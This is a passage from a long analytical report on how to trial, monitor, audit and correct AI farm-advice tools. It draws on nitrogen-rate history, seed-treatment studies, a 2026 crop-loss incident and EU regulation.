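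| Choice for next season | Expected gain over five seasons | Expected gain if half the farms keep following withdrawn advice | Loss next season if the tool is bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait, and test on trial plots only | $28.2 million | $28.2 million | Almost none |
| Release to a random 10% of farms | $28.6 million | $27.8 million | $1.6 million |
| Release to a random 90% of farms | $31.1 million | $24.2 million | $14.4 million |
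| Release to everyone and stop testing | $16.0 million | $16.0 million | $16.0 million |

Testing the advice is worth far more than using it in the first season. A wide release that keeps some farms as a comparison does best when fewer than about one farm in five would continue following the advice after the overseer withdraws it. Above that share, waiting does best. The 10% release is never the best choice in the table, but it is always within $2.5 million of the best and risks little. It would also show whether farmers follow the advice, which trial plots can't.

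Waiting for a second season would raise the chance of a correct decision to 92%, but the expected gain would fall to $25 million because farmers would lose another season's use of a tool that is probably good. In this example, the overseer should therefore decide after one season and continue the trial after release. The answer would change if the tool recommended something hard to undo, such as rootworm-resistant seed. It also depends on the 60%, a judgment the overseer should write down before seeing the next result.

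### When the tool changes before the trial ends

A three-season trial may outlast several versions of the tool. Suppose version 1 gains $10 per hectare in the first season and version 2 gains $30 in the second. The extra $20 may have come from the update or from the weather. If gains vary between seasons with a standard deviation of $20, two seasons would typically differ by about $28 even if nobody had changed the tool.

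The simplest solution is to freeze the version on trial, including any language model that an outside company supplies, since that company's updates could change the advice without the developer noticing. But farmers may then wait years for an obvious improvement. When version 2 arrives, the overseer can instead keep version 1 running on a random share of the trial farms. Both versions then face the same weather, and the comparison measures the update's effect in that season.

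AI updates are less of a problem for trials that test several nitrogen rates, because researchers can reuse the yield response curves to judge later versions. To do this, they must give each version only the information that was available when farmers needed the advice.

Small updates may not need a new trial. The overseer can run both versions on a fixed set of fields and apply the old version's trial results to the new one if the recommended rates barely change. The allowed change has to be small. If the old version was already 30 kg/ha too high on the invented field, another 5 kg/ha would cost the farmer an extra $6.50 per hectare. Small updates can also add up to a large change, so the overseer should compare each new version with the last one that went through a trial.

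## How bad advice goes unnoticed across many farms

A developer can correct a faulty tool only after somebody notices the fault, and farmers can follow poor advice for decades without noticing. Many American maize growers have set their nitrogen rates by one questionable rule since the 1970s.

### The 1.2 Rule

George Stanford, a soil scientist at the US Department of Agriculture, wanted to match fertilizer more closely to maize's needs. In *Rationale for Optimum Nitrogen Fertilization in Corn Production*, Stanford (1973) noted that the average nitrogen rate on fertilized land in the Corn Belt had risen by about 83% between 1964 and 1970. His work led to the 1.2 Rule, under which farmers apply 1.2 pounds of nitrogen for every bushel of maize they expect, or about 21 kg per tonne. Many versions subtract an allowance for nitrogen supplied by the soil or the previous crop. In *Reducing Nutrient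 Loss*, Coppess and Bullock (2018) give the example of a farmer who expects 200 bushels per acre and so applies 240 pounds of nitrogen per acre.

Stanford found that maize at its maximum yield contained about 1.2% nitrogen in its dry matter. Morris, Murrell and colleagues (2018), in *Strengths and Limitations of Nitrogen Rate Recommendations for Corn*, explain how he got from there to the rule. A bushel of maize weighs 56 pounds, of which 49.3 are dry matter if the grain is 12% water. Stanford assumed that the rest of the plant above ground weighs as much as the grain, so each bushel of grain comes with 98.6 pounds of dry matter in total. The nitrogen in it is

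98.6 × 0.012 = 1.18 pounds

which rounds to 1.2. That the percentage and the pounds per bushel are the same number is a coincidence.

The 1.2 pounds is the nitrogen in the crop, and some of it comes from the soil. Stanford's full equation was

fertilizer = (nitrogen in the crop − nitrogen from the soil) / share of fertilizer the crop takes up

Nobody knows the last two quantities when the farmer has to choose a rate. Morris and colleagues cite an average uptake of 37% for maize in the north-central United States, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Many later formulas treated both quantities as constants, so the rate depended only on the expected yield.

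On the invented field, a farmer who correctly expected 9.9 tonnes per hectare and made no allowance for soil nitrogen would apply 209 kg/ha. That is 31 kg/ha above the optimal rate and would cost about $19 per hectare.

Rodriguez, Bullock and Boerngen (2019), in *The Origins, Implications, and Consequences of Yield-Based Nitrogen Fertilizer Management*, concluded that Stanford used very little data, omitted some results for questionable reasons, and did only slight and faulty statistical analysis. They were more sympathetic to the advisers who adopted his rule, because farmers needed some guidance and trials were expensive.

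In an earlier retest, *An Empirical Investigation of the Stanford’s “1.2 Rule” for Nitrogen Fertilizer Recommendation*, Rodriguez and Bullock (2015) analyzed southern experiments from the 1950s that Stanford had used, along with later trials in Illinois, Iowa and Nebraska. They reported that the rule fitted Illinois and Iowa but recommended far too much nitrogen in Alabama, costing the farmer $34 per acre. Their results need careful reading because they divided yield by nitrogen, whereas Stanford's factor is nitrogen divided by yield.

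Inverting Rodriguez and Bullock's estimates changes their findings. The inverted estimates put the plants' nitrogen content between 1.2% and 1.6%, so Stanford's figure for the crop was reasonable. The fertilizer needed to reach maximum yield was about 0.8 pounds per bushel in Illinois and Iowa, 1.6 in Alabama and 2.3 in Mississippi, so the rule would have recommended too much in the Corn Belt and too little in Alabama. No single factor fits all these states, so their main conclusion still holds.

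The rule's defenders argue that critics misread it. Ferguson, Balboa and colleagues write in *Nitrogen for Corn* (2025) that the University of Nebraska has never recommended 1.2 pounds of fertilizer per bushel. The university starts from 1.2 as the crop's total need and subtracts what the soil will supply. They add that the fertilizer requirement will always be below 1.2 unless the soil supplies nothing. That is true only if the crop takes up nearly all the fertilizer. If a crop needs 210 kg/ha of nitrogen, the soil supplies 130, and the crop takes up only 37% of the fertilizer, the farmer has to apply 216 kg/ha to supply the remaining 80.

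Evidence against the rule has been available for about 30 years. Rodriguez and Bullock list five publications from 1991 to 1996 that found its rates were poorly related to the optimal ones. In Illinois trials from 1999 to 2008, maize on rich prairie soils yielded about 12.4 tonnes per hectare with 149 kg/ha of nitrogen. Maize on poorer soils in southern Illinois yielded only 9.0 tonnes and needed 174 kg/ha. Nafziger and colleagues calculate that a yield-based rate would have been about 73 kg/ha too high on the prairie soils and 22 kg/ha too low in the south.

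Starting in 2005, seven Corn Belt states switched to the MRTN method, which averages the results of past trials. But Rodriguez, Bullock and Boerngen found in 2019 that yield-based formulas were still among the main algorithms in nearly all the nitrogen software sold to farmers. According to SDSU Extension, the yield-based approach was still one of the two main systems in the United States in 2023. Nafziger and colleagues report that farmers have been slow to accept MRTN because its rates are substantially lower. Rodriguez and Bullock concluded that the yield-based rule has little scientific support and that people kept using it mainly because so many already did.

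### Why a bigger crop may not need more fertilizer

A bigger crop contains more nitrogen, which makes the rule seem sensible, but the extra nitrogen doesn't have to come from fertilizer. Nafziger and colleagues point out that the warm, moist conditions and rich soils that produce high yields also release more nitrogen from organic matter.

Thorburn, Biggs and colleagues (2024), in *The nitrogen fertilizer conundrum*, examined whether weather was another part of the explanation. They simulated 16 consecutive maize crops near Ames, Iowa, and five years of sugarcane in northeastern Australia. They kept management and the prices used to calculate the optimal rates the same every year. The table shows four of the maize crops.

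| Year | Yield at the optimal rate | Optimal rate | Rate at 21 kg per tonne |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | 6.6 t/ha | 147 kg/ha | 139 kg/ha |
| 2003 | 9.0 t/ha | 212 kg/ha | 189 kg/ha |
| 2007 | 9.8 t/ha | 144 kg/ha | 206 kg/ha |
| 1999 | 10.9 t/ha | 210 kg/ha | 229 kg/ha |

The 2007 crop was almost 50% larger than the 2001 crop but needed slightly less fertilizer. Across all 16 crops, yield explained 26% of the variation in the optimal rate. For sugarcane, it explained only 11%, and bigger sugarcane crops tended to need less nitrogen.

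To find out why, Thorburn and colleagues tracked where the nitrogen went in the simulations. Each tonne of maize grain removed between 13.7 and 17.3 kg of nitrogen. The nitrogen lost to air and water varied far more, from 0.4 to 9.4 kg per tonne, and was higher in wet years. Sugarcane was more complicated because it can take up more nitrogen than it needs and store it in the stem.

A perfect yield forecast would therefore do little to help a farmer choose a nitrogen rate. The farmer would also need to know how much nitrogen would wash away that season. Even a perfect rainfall forecast might not be enough, since the maize crop that needed the most nitrogen grew in a year with only 16% more rain than average.

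These loss figures come from a simulator, which can be badly wrong about the optimal rate in a single year. The broader finding has better support, because Nafziger and colleagues found no correlation between yield and the optimal rate in 284 real trials in central Illinois.

The simulations also suggest why the rule looked right for so long. The average requirement was 19.1 kg of nitrogen per tonne of maize, close to the rule's 21. An adviser who checked the rule against an average of many seasons at Ames would have found little wrong with it, even though its recommendation for 2007 was more than 60 kg/ha too high.

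The same thing can happen on the invented field. It yields 9.9 tonnes at the optimal rate in both the expected season and the warm, wet one, but the optimal rate falls from 177.5 kg/ha to 137.5 in the warm, wet season. The rule would recommend 209 kg/ha in both seasons, so the cost of following it would rise from about $19 to $102 per hectare.

### Insecticide on soybean seed

Deciding on seed treatment is simpler than choosing a nitrogen rate, because a farmer either buys treated seed or doesn't. Neonicotinoids are insecticides that companies often apply to seed before selling it. Farmers have planted about half of the US soybean area with treated seed, according to University of Wisconsin Extension's *New research finds that soybean neonicotinoid seed treatments provide farmers negligible benefits*.

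In *Benefits of Neonicotinoid Seed Treatments to Soybean Production*, the US Environmental Protection Agency concluded that the treatments provide little or no overall benefit in most situations. Researchers later combined 194 randomized trials run in 14 states between 2006 and 2017. Conley's *Neonicotinoid Soybean Seed Treatments Provide Negligible Benefits to US Farmers* reports that seed treated with both a fungicide and a neonicotinoid yielded at most 2 bushels per acre (about 130 kg/ha) more on average, and that evidence that this gain covered the cost was inconsistent. Farmers who ran their own comparisons for Practical Farmers of Iowa's *Are neonicotinoid seed treatments in soybean production worth it?* measured no effect on yield at any location.

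Defenders reply that a national average hides places where the insects are worse. *Value of Neonicotinoid Insecticide Seed Treatments in Mid-South Soybean* (North and colleagues, 2016) analyzed 170 trials in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee. Adding a neonicotinoid to a fungicide raised yields by an average of about 130 kg/ha and significantly increased economic returns in four of the ten years. This is reasonable evidence for using the treatment in that region, but not for using it by default in Iowa.

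Defenders also describe the treatment as insurance, because farmers have to order seed before they know how bad the insects will be. Insurance can be worth buying even if it loses money on average. But trials spread over 12 years should include some bad insect years, so the average gain already counts much of the insurance benefit. If treatment costs $20 per hectare each year and prevents a $200 loss one year in 20, it returns $10 a year on average, and a farmer who could survive the occasional loss would do better without it.

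### Why farmers don't find out

In both cases, the harm to any one farm is small compared with the ordinary variation in its harvests. On the invented field, applying 30 kg/ha too much nitrogen costs the farmer $18 per hectare, and detecting that loss takes about 800 strips at each rate. A farmer who planted one strip at each rate every year would need about 800 years, or perhaps 200 with well-matched strips.

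Farmers can easily blame the weather for any loss that does appear. Suppose profit varies from year to year with a standard deviation of $160 per hectare, and a farmer initially sees a 50% chance that the tool's rate is wrong and costs $18 per hectare each harvest. Suppose the farmer also reasons perfectly and knows the average profit at the right rate. If the tool's rate is wrong, 20 harvests would typically raise the farmer's suspicion only from 50% to 53%. About 40% of the time, luck would leave the farmer more confident in the wrong rate than at the start.

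Studies of African fertilizer markets suggest that real farmers have the same trouble. Bold, Kaizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Lemon Technologies and Adoption*, tested fertilizer from Ugandan markets and found that 30% of the nutrient was missing. They argued that yields vary too much for farmers to learn easily how good their fertilizer is. *Misperceived Quality*, by Michelson, Fairbairn and colleagues (2021), reports that nearly all of 633 fertilizer samples from Tanzania met nitrogen standards, but farmers doubted the fertilizer's quality, partly because much of it looked degraded.

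*Misattribution Prevents Learning* (Hoel, Michelson and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies that found nearly all fertilizer in the region to be good, so the Ugandan result may be unusual. The paper explains farmers' persistent distrust of fertilizer with a model in which they blame bad fertilizer for harvests that bad luck or poor management spoiled. Unpredictable harvests can therefore lead farmers to reject good advice as well as to miss bad advice.

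Farmers can also miss a problem because they never look at its cause. In *Learning Through Noticing*, Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014) studied experienced seaweed farmers in Indonesia, who grow their crop from cuttings called pods. Most paid no attention to pod size, and trials on their own plots suggested that many were using the wrong size. Even after taking part in the trials and having access to the results, the farmers didn't change what they did until the researchers gave them a summary showing the connection between pod size and income.

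The seaweed experiment is encouraging in that a clear summary worked where years of experience had not. But someone first had to suspect that pod size mattered. A farmer who gets a single nitrogen rate from an app may have even less reason to question it than a seaweed farmer has to question the size of the pods he cuts by hand.

As advice spreads, it also becomes harder to compare farms that follow it with farms that don't. By 1971, farmers were applying nitrogen to between 93% and 100% of the maize area in the Corn Belt and five neighboring states, according to Stanford. Someone who wanted to know what the soil could supply without fertilizer would have found few ordinary fields to study. The same happens when nearly every farm in a district uses one tool. If 990 of 1,000 farms follow its advice, comparing them with the other ten is about as precise as comparing 20 farms with 20. The ten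 are also likely to be unusual, perhaps because their owners are organic growers or about to retire.

Some advisers have little reason to look for the error because they sell the input. On a million hectares like the invented field, an extra 30 kg/ha of nitrogen would add $27 million to fertilizer sales but only $9 million to the value of the grain. This incentive can affect even honest advisers, since customers rarely complain about too much nitrogen.

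*Does It Matter Who Advises Farmers?* (Wuepper, Roleff and Finger, 2021) studied Swiss fruit growers dealing with an invasive fly. Growers who relied on private advisers were more likely to use synthetic insecticides, and those who relied on public advisers were more likely to use preventive measures such as nets. Growers chose their own advisers, so part of the difference may reflect what they already preferred. An AI adviser from a company that sells fertilizer could similarly become biased toward recommending fertilizer if its developers judged it by sales or customer satisfaction.

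### When many farms share one model

Farmers misjudged nitrogen rates long before they had software, but their mistakes varied from farm to farm. A hypothetical region has 10,000 farms of 100 hectares each, a million hectares in all, and every field is like the invented one. If farmers there choose their own rates, they are typically wrong by 30 kg/ha, some too high and some too low. If they instead follow a tool that recommends 30 kg/ha too much, they all err in the same direction.

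| Errors | Nitrogen above the optimal total | Profit lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent, typically 30 kg/ha either way | Typically within 300 tonnes of zero | $18 million a year |
| The same 30 kg/ha too much on every farm | 30,000 tonnes | $18 million a year |

Independent errors cancel out when nitrogen is added up across farms, but the lost profits do not, because farmers lose money whether they apply too much or too little. Switching from their own judgment to the tool would therefore leave these farmers no worse off on average, but people downstream would be much worse off. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the errors would typically make the region's total wrong by about 9,500 tonnes, compared with 300 if the errors were independent.

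A shared error is also harder to see. When neighbors use different rates, farmers can compare their crops with those next door, and researchers can compare farms after allowing for differences in soil and skill. These comparisons don't reveal a mistake that every farm makes, because no farm looks worse than the rest. If a tool recommended 60 kg/ha too little across the region, the farms would together lose almost 790,000 tonnes of maize in one season. Every farmer would see the neighbors' yields fall too, and bad weather would be the obvious explanation.

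Human advisers can spread a shared error too, as they did with the 1.2 Rule through universities, consultants and software. AI could spread one faster and make it harder to trace. Apps from two competing companies may seem to give independent opinions but use the same language model. Ferguson and colleagues report that they still often hear the mistaken claim that Nebraska recommends 1.2 pounds of fertilizer per bushel. A chatbot that draws on the public web could easily repeat it to farmers who have never heard of Stanford's work.

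One advantage of a shared model is that the developer can correct the error for all 10,000 farms in a single update, but only once somebody has found it. By contrast, advisers have spent about 20 years trying to persuade maize growers, one at a time, to give up yield-based rates.

### Failures that make the news

Some mistakes are obvious. In July 2026, a 67-year-old farmer named Wu, from Chuzhou in eastern China, asked an AI app how to control weeds and insects in his sesame. The app gave him a complete spraying plan that included the herbicide fomesafen. The next day the seedlings were dying faster than the weeds, and he lost all 10 hectares. The Chinese newspaper New Express (新快报) reported the case on 1 August in *农户按AI给的办法喷农药，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026).

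Fomesafen kills broadleaf weeds in soybeans, and sesame is a broadleaf plant. A local pesticide dealer could have told Wu not to spray it on sesame. When he went back to complain, the app identified fomesafen as the cause. Its customer service said the app has no knowledge base of its own and combines public information from the internet.

Wu had doubted the app when he started using it more than a year earlier, but its answers about when to spray and fertilize seemed sound, and he gradually came to follow its advice completely. He told reporters that a single warning to be careful would have prevented the loss. The app did display a line in small type saying that its answers might contain errors, but he had never noticed it.

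A run of good answers is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If one answer in 100 would destroy a crop, a farmer who followed 50 answers would still have about a 60% chance of losing no crops. The good answers may also have been to easier questions. Good advice on common crops is little evidence that the AI can recommend the right herbicide for sesame, and some advice that seemed to work may have lost the farmer money. A farmer who stops checking after a good year will be even less likely to question a nitrogen rate, because a wrong rate doesn't kill the crop.

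Within two weeks, English-language technology sites had covered the story, including TechSpot in *Farmer trusted AI after it gave good advice* (2026) and TechRadar in *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops*. The story was easy to report because the damage appeared overnight, it affected one farmer, and he still had the conversation with the app on his phone.

A reporter would find none of this in a case of excess nitrogen. Suppose Wu's loss came to $2,000 per hectare, or $20,000 in all. Farmers who applied 30 kg/ha too much nitrogen across a million hectares would lose $18 million a year, equal to 900 losses like Wu's, before counting any harm to rivers. Nine hundred dead crops would probably lead a government to suspend the app. The nitrogen error might never lead to a complaint, so an overseer who relied on incident reports would rank the two tools in the wrong order.

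## Monitoring advice in use and correcting it

Incident reports won't reveal a nitrogen rate that is slightly too high everywhere, so an overseer has to look for such errors deliberately. That takes records that link each harvest to the advice behind it.

### What to record

Suppose a soil test in autumn 2028 shows that a field has lost much of its nitrogen, and the farmer remembers a tool recommending a lower nitrogen rate in 2026. To find out whether the tool was at fault, the overseer needs to know what information the farmer entered, which version of the tool was used, what it recommended, and how much nitrogen the farmer then spread.

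| What to record | Example | What happens without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | Field boundary, soil nitrate, expected rainfall, prices, the farmer's exact question | Nobody can tell a faulty tool from faulty information |
| Version | The tool, any language model behind it, its instructions and source documents | Nobody can trace a fault to an update |
| Advice | 207.5 kg/ha, with any range or warning shown | The overseer has to rely on the farmer's memory |
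| Action | 190 kg/ha, from the spreader's records | The overseer may blame the tool for a rate nobody applied |
| Outcome | Yield, prices, later soil tests | Nobody learns whether the advice was right |

The record should contain the language model's full answer as well as its version number, because an outside company may retire the model, and then nobody can ask it the same question again. Filing records by field boundary rather than by user account also helps, because a field's owner or a farmer's phone can change.

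Software can automatically log a system's inputs, version and advice, but someone has to collect information on what people did with the advice and what happened afterward. *Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI adviser on crop pests in Ghana that sends its drafts to government extension officers for checking. It logs each question, the first draft, the final advice, whether an officer changed the draft, the response time, and whether the draft came from a store of approved answers or from a language model. These records are enough to study the officers' corrections, but they don't include what the farmer sprayed or what happened to the crop.

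Because following up every farm would be expensive, an overseer can collect data on actions and outcomes from a random sample chosen before the season starts, and include farmers who stop using the tool.

### Why outcomes disappear after release

Even a complete log doesn't record what would have happened under different advice. During a trial, some fields get another treatment for comparison, but that comparison ends after release, when every user's field gets the tool's advice.

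Schultzberg analyzes a similar loss of evidence among software developers who release updates with high proxy scores, drop those with low scores, and run experiments only on the rest. If high scores then stop leading to better outcomes, the developers have no experiments on the high-scoring updates, where the harm occurs.

Schultzberg proves that the share of harmful updates among the untested releases could be anything from 0% to 100%, and the experiments that were run could still produce exactly the same data. So no statistical test on those data can reveal the true share.

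In a simulation, developers considered 150 updates in each period. From the seventh period on, updates that raised the score beyond a certain point helped users less and less, as might happen if developers had learned to optimize for the test rather than for users. The developers kept releasing about 19 untested updates per period. About six of these (31%) were harmful, although the method was supposed to keep that share to at most 10%. A monitor that tracked the remaining experiments detected the failure in only 1.7% of runs.

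The remedy is an audit trial, a randomized comparison that an overseer runs on a sample of cases once an advisory system is in use. When the simulated developers ran experiments on a random 40% of the updates they would otherwise have released untested, they detected the failure in 96% of runs, typically three or four periods after it began. Harmful releases after the failure fell from 59 to 23 per run. The audits didn't delay any release, because developers can release an update to most users while a small group keeps the old version.

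Copying this scheme directly would be too slow for a farm tool. The simulated developers audited about eight updates per period, so they needed roughly 27 audited updates to detect the failure. A tool updated twice a year would take more than 13 years to reach 27, even if the overseer audited every update. But a popular tool advises on thousands of fields every season, so an overseer can audit fields as well as updates.

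### Check strips

A check strip is a small part of a field that the farmer manages differently from the tool's advice in order to compare it with the rest of the field. Without check strips, this comparison is lost once a tool is in general use.

The hypothetical region has a million hectares like the invented field, divided into 100,000 fields of 10 hectares. A tool recommends 207.5 kg/ha of nitrogen on all of them, which is 30 kg/ha too much and costs farmers $18 million a year. The overseer picks 1,000 fields at random and asks each farmer to apply the recommended rate on one strip and 30 kg/ha less on the strip next to it.

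At 177.5 kg/ha, the optimal rate, the check strip earns $18 per hectare more. On one field, nobody could see this, because the profits of two neighboring strips differ by chance with an SD of $181. Averaged over 1,000 fields, the noise is much smaller:

standard error = $181 / √1,000 = $5.70

The $18 difference is about three times the standard error, so the audit has an 88% chance of finding a statistically significant difference after one harvest.

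The result needs careful reading, because equal profits on the two strips don't mean that the advice is right. On the invented field,

extra profit on the check strip = $1.20 × error − $18

where the error is how far the tool's rate is above the optimal rate, in kg/ha.

| Tool's error | Extra profit on the check strip |
| --- | --- |
| 30 kg/ha too low | −$54/ha |
| None | −$18/ha |
| 15 kg/ha too high | 0 |
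| 30 kg/ha too high | $18/ha |
| 60 kg/ha too high | $54/ha |

With 1,000 fields, the overseer can use this formula to estimate the tool's average error to within about 9 kg/ha. In practice, the overseer knows the shape of the yield response curve only roughly, so it would be better to have half the farmers apply 30 kg/ha less than the advice and the other half 30 kg/ha more. If the tool is right, both groups should lose about the same amount. If the group applying less does better, the tool is recommending too much.

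The precision of an audit depends on the number of fields in it, not on their share of the total. A thousand fields is 1% of this region, but N-FACT had only about 8,000 users in 2025, so an equally precise audit of it would need about one field for every eight users. Changing the rate by a larger amount reduces the number of fields needed. If the rate were cut by 60 kg/ha instead of 30, 250 fields would measure the tool's error as precisely as 1,000. If the advice is right, each strip would lose four times as much profit, so the total loss would be the same, but the overseer would have fewer farmers to recruit. Nafziger and colleagues describe a similar project in Illinois, meant to compare rates close to the recommended one with rates 56 to 67 kg/ha higher.

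### What check strips cost and what they miss

Farmers shouldn't have to pay for the audit. If the tool's advice is right, a cut of 30 kg/ha on a strip the size of those in Iowa costs a farmer about $6.50, or $6,500 across all 1,000 fields. Marking out the strips and weighing the grain would cost much more. Even at $500 per field, the audit would cost $500,000 a year, which is small compared with an $18 million error. The developer, or the government agency promoting the tool, could pay each farmer a flat fee agreed before planting, because compensating farmers for the losses they report would encourage them to report low yields.

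Pest control is harder to audit this way. An unsprayed strip could lose most of its crop and spread insects to the rest of the field or to a neighbor's. Comparing two approved products, or two spraying dates that specialists consider reasonable, would be safer.

An audit's results also depend on that season's weather. In a warm, wet year, check strips at 147.5 kg/ha would earn $30 per hectare more than strips at the usually correct rate of 177.5 kg/ha, so the audit has to continue every year.

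Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If the tool recommends 30 kg/ha too much on half of the fields and 30 kg/ha too little on the other half, the check strips will lose an average of $18 per hectare, exactly as they would with a perfect tool. Dividing the results by soil or region can reveal the problem, but it makes each estimate less precise. With ten groups of 100 fields, the margin of error for each group is about 30 kg/ha.

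The tool should give its advice before anyone selects the fields to audit, so that the developer can't take special care with those fields. The overseer should record which farmers refuse to take part, since they may have the poorest land. Keeping some check strips in the same place for several years would show slow effects that don't appear in a single harvest, such as a gradual loss of soil nitrogen.

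### Faster alarms

Check strips give results once a year, which is too late to catch a recommendation for a herbicide that kills the crop overnight. An overseer can get earlier warnings from the tool's records, from specialists and from farmers.

The easiest alarm to run tracks the advice itself. Suppose recommended rates vary between fields with an SD of 40 kg/ha, and 500 farmers use the tool each week. The weekly average then has a standard error of 1.8 kg/ha, so a sudden jump of 10 kg/ha would be obvious. The jump could have a good cause, such as a fall in the price of nitrogen. To find its source, the overseer can put last month's questions through the current version. If the answers have changed, the tool has changed; otherwise, farmers must be entering something different, perhaps soil nitrate in the wrong units or a crop that the developer never tested. But a tool that has recommended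 30 kg/ha too much since its first day will never trigger this alarm, because its average hasn't shifted.

Disagreement between models can help identify doubtful cases. The overseer can run a second model on every question, preferably one from a different company, and have a specialist review any field where the two recommended rates differ by more than, say, 60 kg/ha. Agreement is less informative because models often make the same mistakes.

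Specialists can also review advice regularly. In training workshops, officers checked 135 reports from the Ghanaian system that Li and colleagues built. They accepted the advice in 116 and made substantive changes to the other 19, or 14%. In 16 of the 19, the changes concerned the choice or dose of pesticide, such as adding a locally sold brand or an exact dilution. A developer could use this pattern to find where the system needs better data.

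Li and colleagues then tested whether an AI judge could do the checking. It flagged 16 of the 19 reports that the officers had changed and two that they had accepted. (The paper gives the judge's accuracy as 91.9%, but these counts give 96%.) The judge then scored the system's answers to 1,240 simulated reports and rated 94% as compliant with all the pesticide rules. No officer reviewed those answers and no farmer followed them, so the 94% is much weaker evidence than the officers' corrections.

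In the same simulation, about 60% of the reports were similar enough to an earlier case for the system to reuse an approved answer. Reuse saves time, but if an officer approves a wrong dose, every later farmer with a similar problem may get it too. Reviewers should check a sample of reused answers as well as new ones. Mixing in a few answers with known errors would show whether the reviewers are still reading carefully.

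A small random sample is enough to find common errors but not rare ones. If 2% of answers are dangerous, reviewers who read 150 have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one in 1,000 is dangerous, they need to read about 3,000 for the same chance. Reviewers should read more of the answers that could do the most harm, such as herbicide doses for uncommon crops, and a smaller random sample of the rest.

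Farmers' complaints are the fastest warning of a dead crop. The app should make damage easy to report and link each report to the record of the advice, so the overseer can quickly find everyone else who got the same answer. A lack of complaints is weak evidence that nitrogen advice is right, since farmers rarely notice or mind a rate that is too high.

### Deciding in advance when to act

A developer can nearly always blame the weather for a bad result, so an overseer should decide before the season how to respond to each kind of evidence. The thresholds below are examples for a tool that advises on both nitrogen and pesticides.

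| Evidence | Response | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One credible report that following the advice destroyed a crop or poisoned someone | Block that advice while a specialist investigates | The same day |
| The average answer to a fixed set of questions moves by more than 10 kg/ha without explanation | Return to the previous version | Within days |
| Check strips indicate an average error above 15 kg/ha | Re-estimate the rates, including the new results | Before the next season |
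| Over three seasons, check strips at a single regional rate earn at least as much as the tool's rates | Withdraw the tool's rates and give the regional rate | Before the next season |

One season's audit rarely justifies correcting the whole error it finds. Suppose check strips show that the tool's rate was 30 kg/ha too high this year. Optimal rates vary between seasons with an SD of about 31 kg/ha, judging by the three years of Iowa trials, so much of the 30 may be due to the weather. If the overseer's earlier evidence suggested that the tool was right on average, give or take an SD of 15 kg/ha, the best estimate of its long-run error is

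30 × 15² / (15² + 31² + 4.8²) = 5.6 kg/ha

where 4.8 is the standard error of the audit's own estimate. The overseer should lower the rate by about 6 kg/ha and repeat the audit. If five seasons in a row gave an average error of 30 kg/ha, the correction would grow to 16.

A broken proxy calls for a stronger response than recalibration. In Schultzberg's simulation, developers who used the audit results to recalibrate the proxy and kept releasing updates without experiments made 31 harmful releases per run, compared with 23 for those who went back to testing every update. After the proxy failed, no rule based on its score alone could have kept the share of harmful releases below 21%.

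### Yearly re-estimation

State researchers already correct the Corn Belt's nitrogen rate calculator, which uses the MRTN method, in roughly this way. They add new trials to its database and drop old ones, and the recommended rate changes with the data. In southern Illinois, the rate for maize after soybeans rose from 192 kg/ha in 2015 to 224 in 2021, according to Nafziger and colleagues. The 2018 trials alone raised the next year's rate by more than 11 kg/ha. A jump that large from one season suggests the database was still fairly sensitive to the weather. Nafziger and colleagues recommend running a few validation trials every year to see whether the rate based on earlier data predicts the crop's current response.

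N-FACT has the data for similar corrections. The Iowa Nitrogen Initiative released it in February 2025 with a trial data explorer, according to Iowa Corn's *2025 February Stewardship Advocate* (2025). Farmers and outside researchers can therefore compare optimal rates across places and years. Iowa State University publishes new trial results each spring. However, the university recruits volunteers for the trials, and they may differ from the tool's users. Check strips on a random sample of users' fields would show whether the rates work as well there.

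### Release, withdrawal and notice

Corrected advice can be wrong too, so it should reach farmers in stages. The length of each stage should depend on how soon a mistake would show. An overseer could give new herbicide advice to 1% of users and wait three weeks for signs of damage before giving it to more. For a new nitrogen formula, each stage takes a season, and a random group should keep the old formula for comparison.

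Withdrawing advice leaves a gap that farmers will fill with something else, possibly the same advice from an old screenshot. The tool should therefore offer a replacement, such as the regional rate or an extension agent's phone number, and the developer should tell past users directly. The most useful message depends on how far each farmer has got:

- Farmers who haven't spread the nitrogen need the corrected rate.
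- Farmers who have spread part of it may be able to reduce or skip the next dose.
- Farmers who have spread all of it should test the soil after harvest, because leftover nitrate could reduce what the next crop needs.

The developer can send the right message to each group only if the log records what farmers did as well as what the tool recommended.

### Who is responsible

The developer is best placed to keep the log and run the fast alarms, since it controls the software. Someone else should choose the check strips and analyze the results, especially if the developer also sells fertilizer. University extension services and public research institutes already run trials of this kind. A government that buys or promotes a tool can write all of this into the contract, including access to the log, money for audits and the right to suspend the advice.

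European law is unlikely to require monitoring or correction of ordinary farm advice from AI. The EU's AI Act puts its main duties on "high-risk" systems, whose providers must keep logs, correct faults and monitor the system after release. Val (2025), in *The EU AI Act and the Food System*, found that the Act's list of high-risk uses leaves out the food system. The Act mainly reaches farming through AI safety components in tractors and other machinery, such as the system that keeps a driverless tractor from hitting people. Val also criticizes the Act for neglecting the environment, so nitrate pollution in a river would be a weak argument for applying the Act to a fertilizer tool.

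Later documents support the same conclusion. The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, by datalawgy, reports that the drafts give agricultural yield forecasting as an example of something that is not a safety component. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and narrowed the definition of a safety function to preventing or reducing risks to people or property. It excludes systems that their providers intend only to assist users or optimize performance, which reasonably describes a fertilizer tool.

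The amendment also postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Machinery moves to its own safety law, which should have equivalent requirements by August 2028. A robot sprayer's system for avoiding people could therefore come under monitoring duties, while the chatbot that chose the chemical would not. The chatbot must still tell users that they are dealing with an AI, under rules in force since August 2026. The Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, with a voluntary template that the developer of a farm tool could adopt.

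Pesticide law is much stricter. Under the EU's Regulation 1107/2009, a company needs authorization before it can sell a pesticide, and it has to report new evidence of harm afterwards. Farmers have to record the product, dose, date, area and crop each time they spray, and keep the records for at least three years. If they also had to record which tool and version recommended the treatment, an inspector investigating damage in one field could find other fields where farmers followed the same advice.

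## Training an AI adviser when results come late

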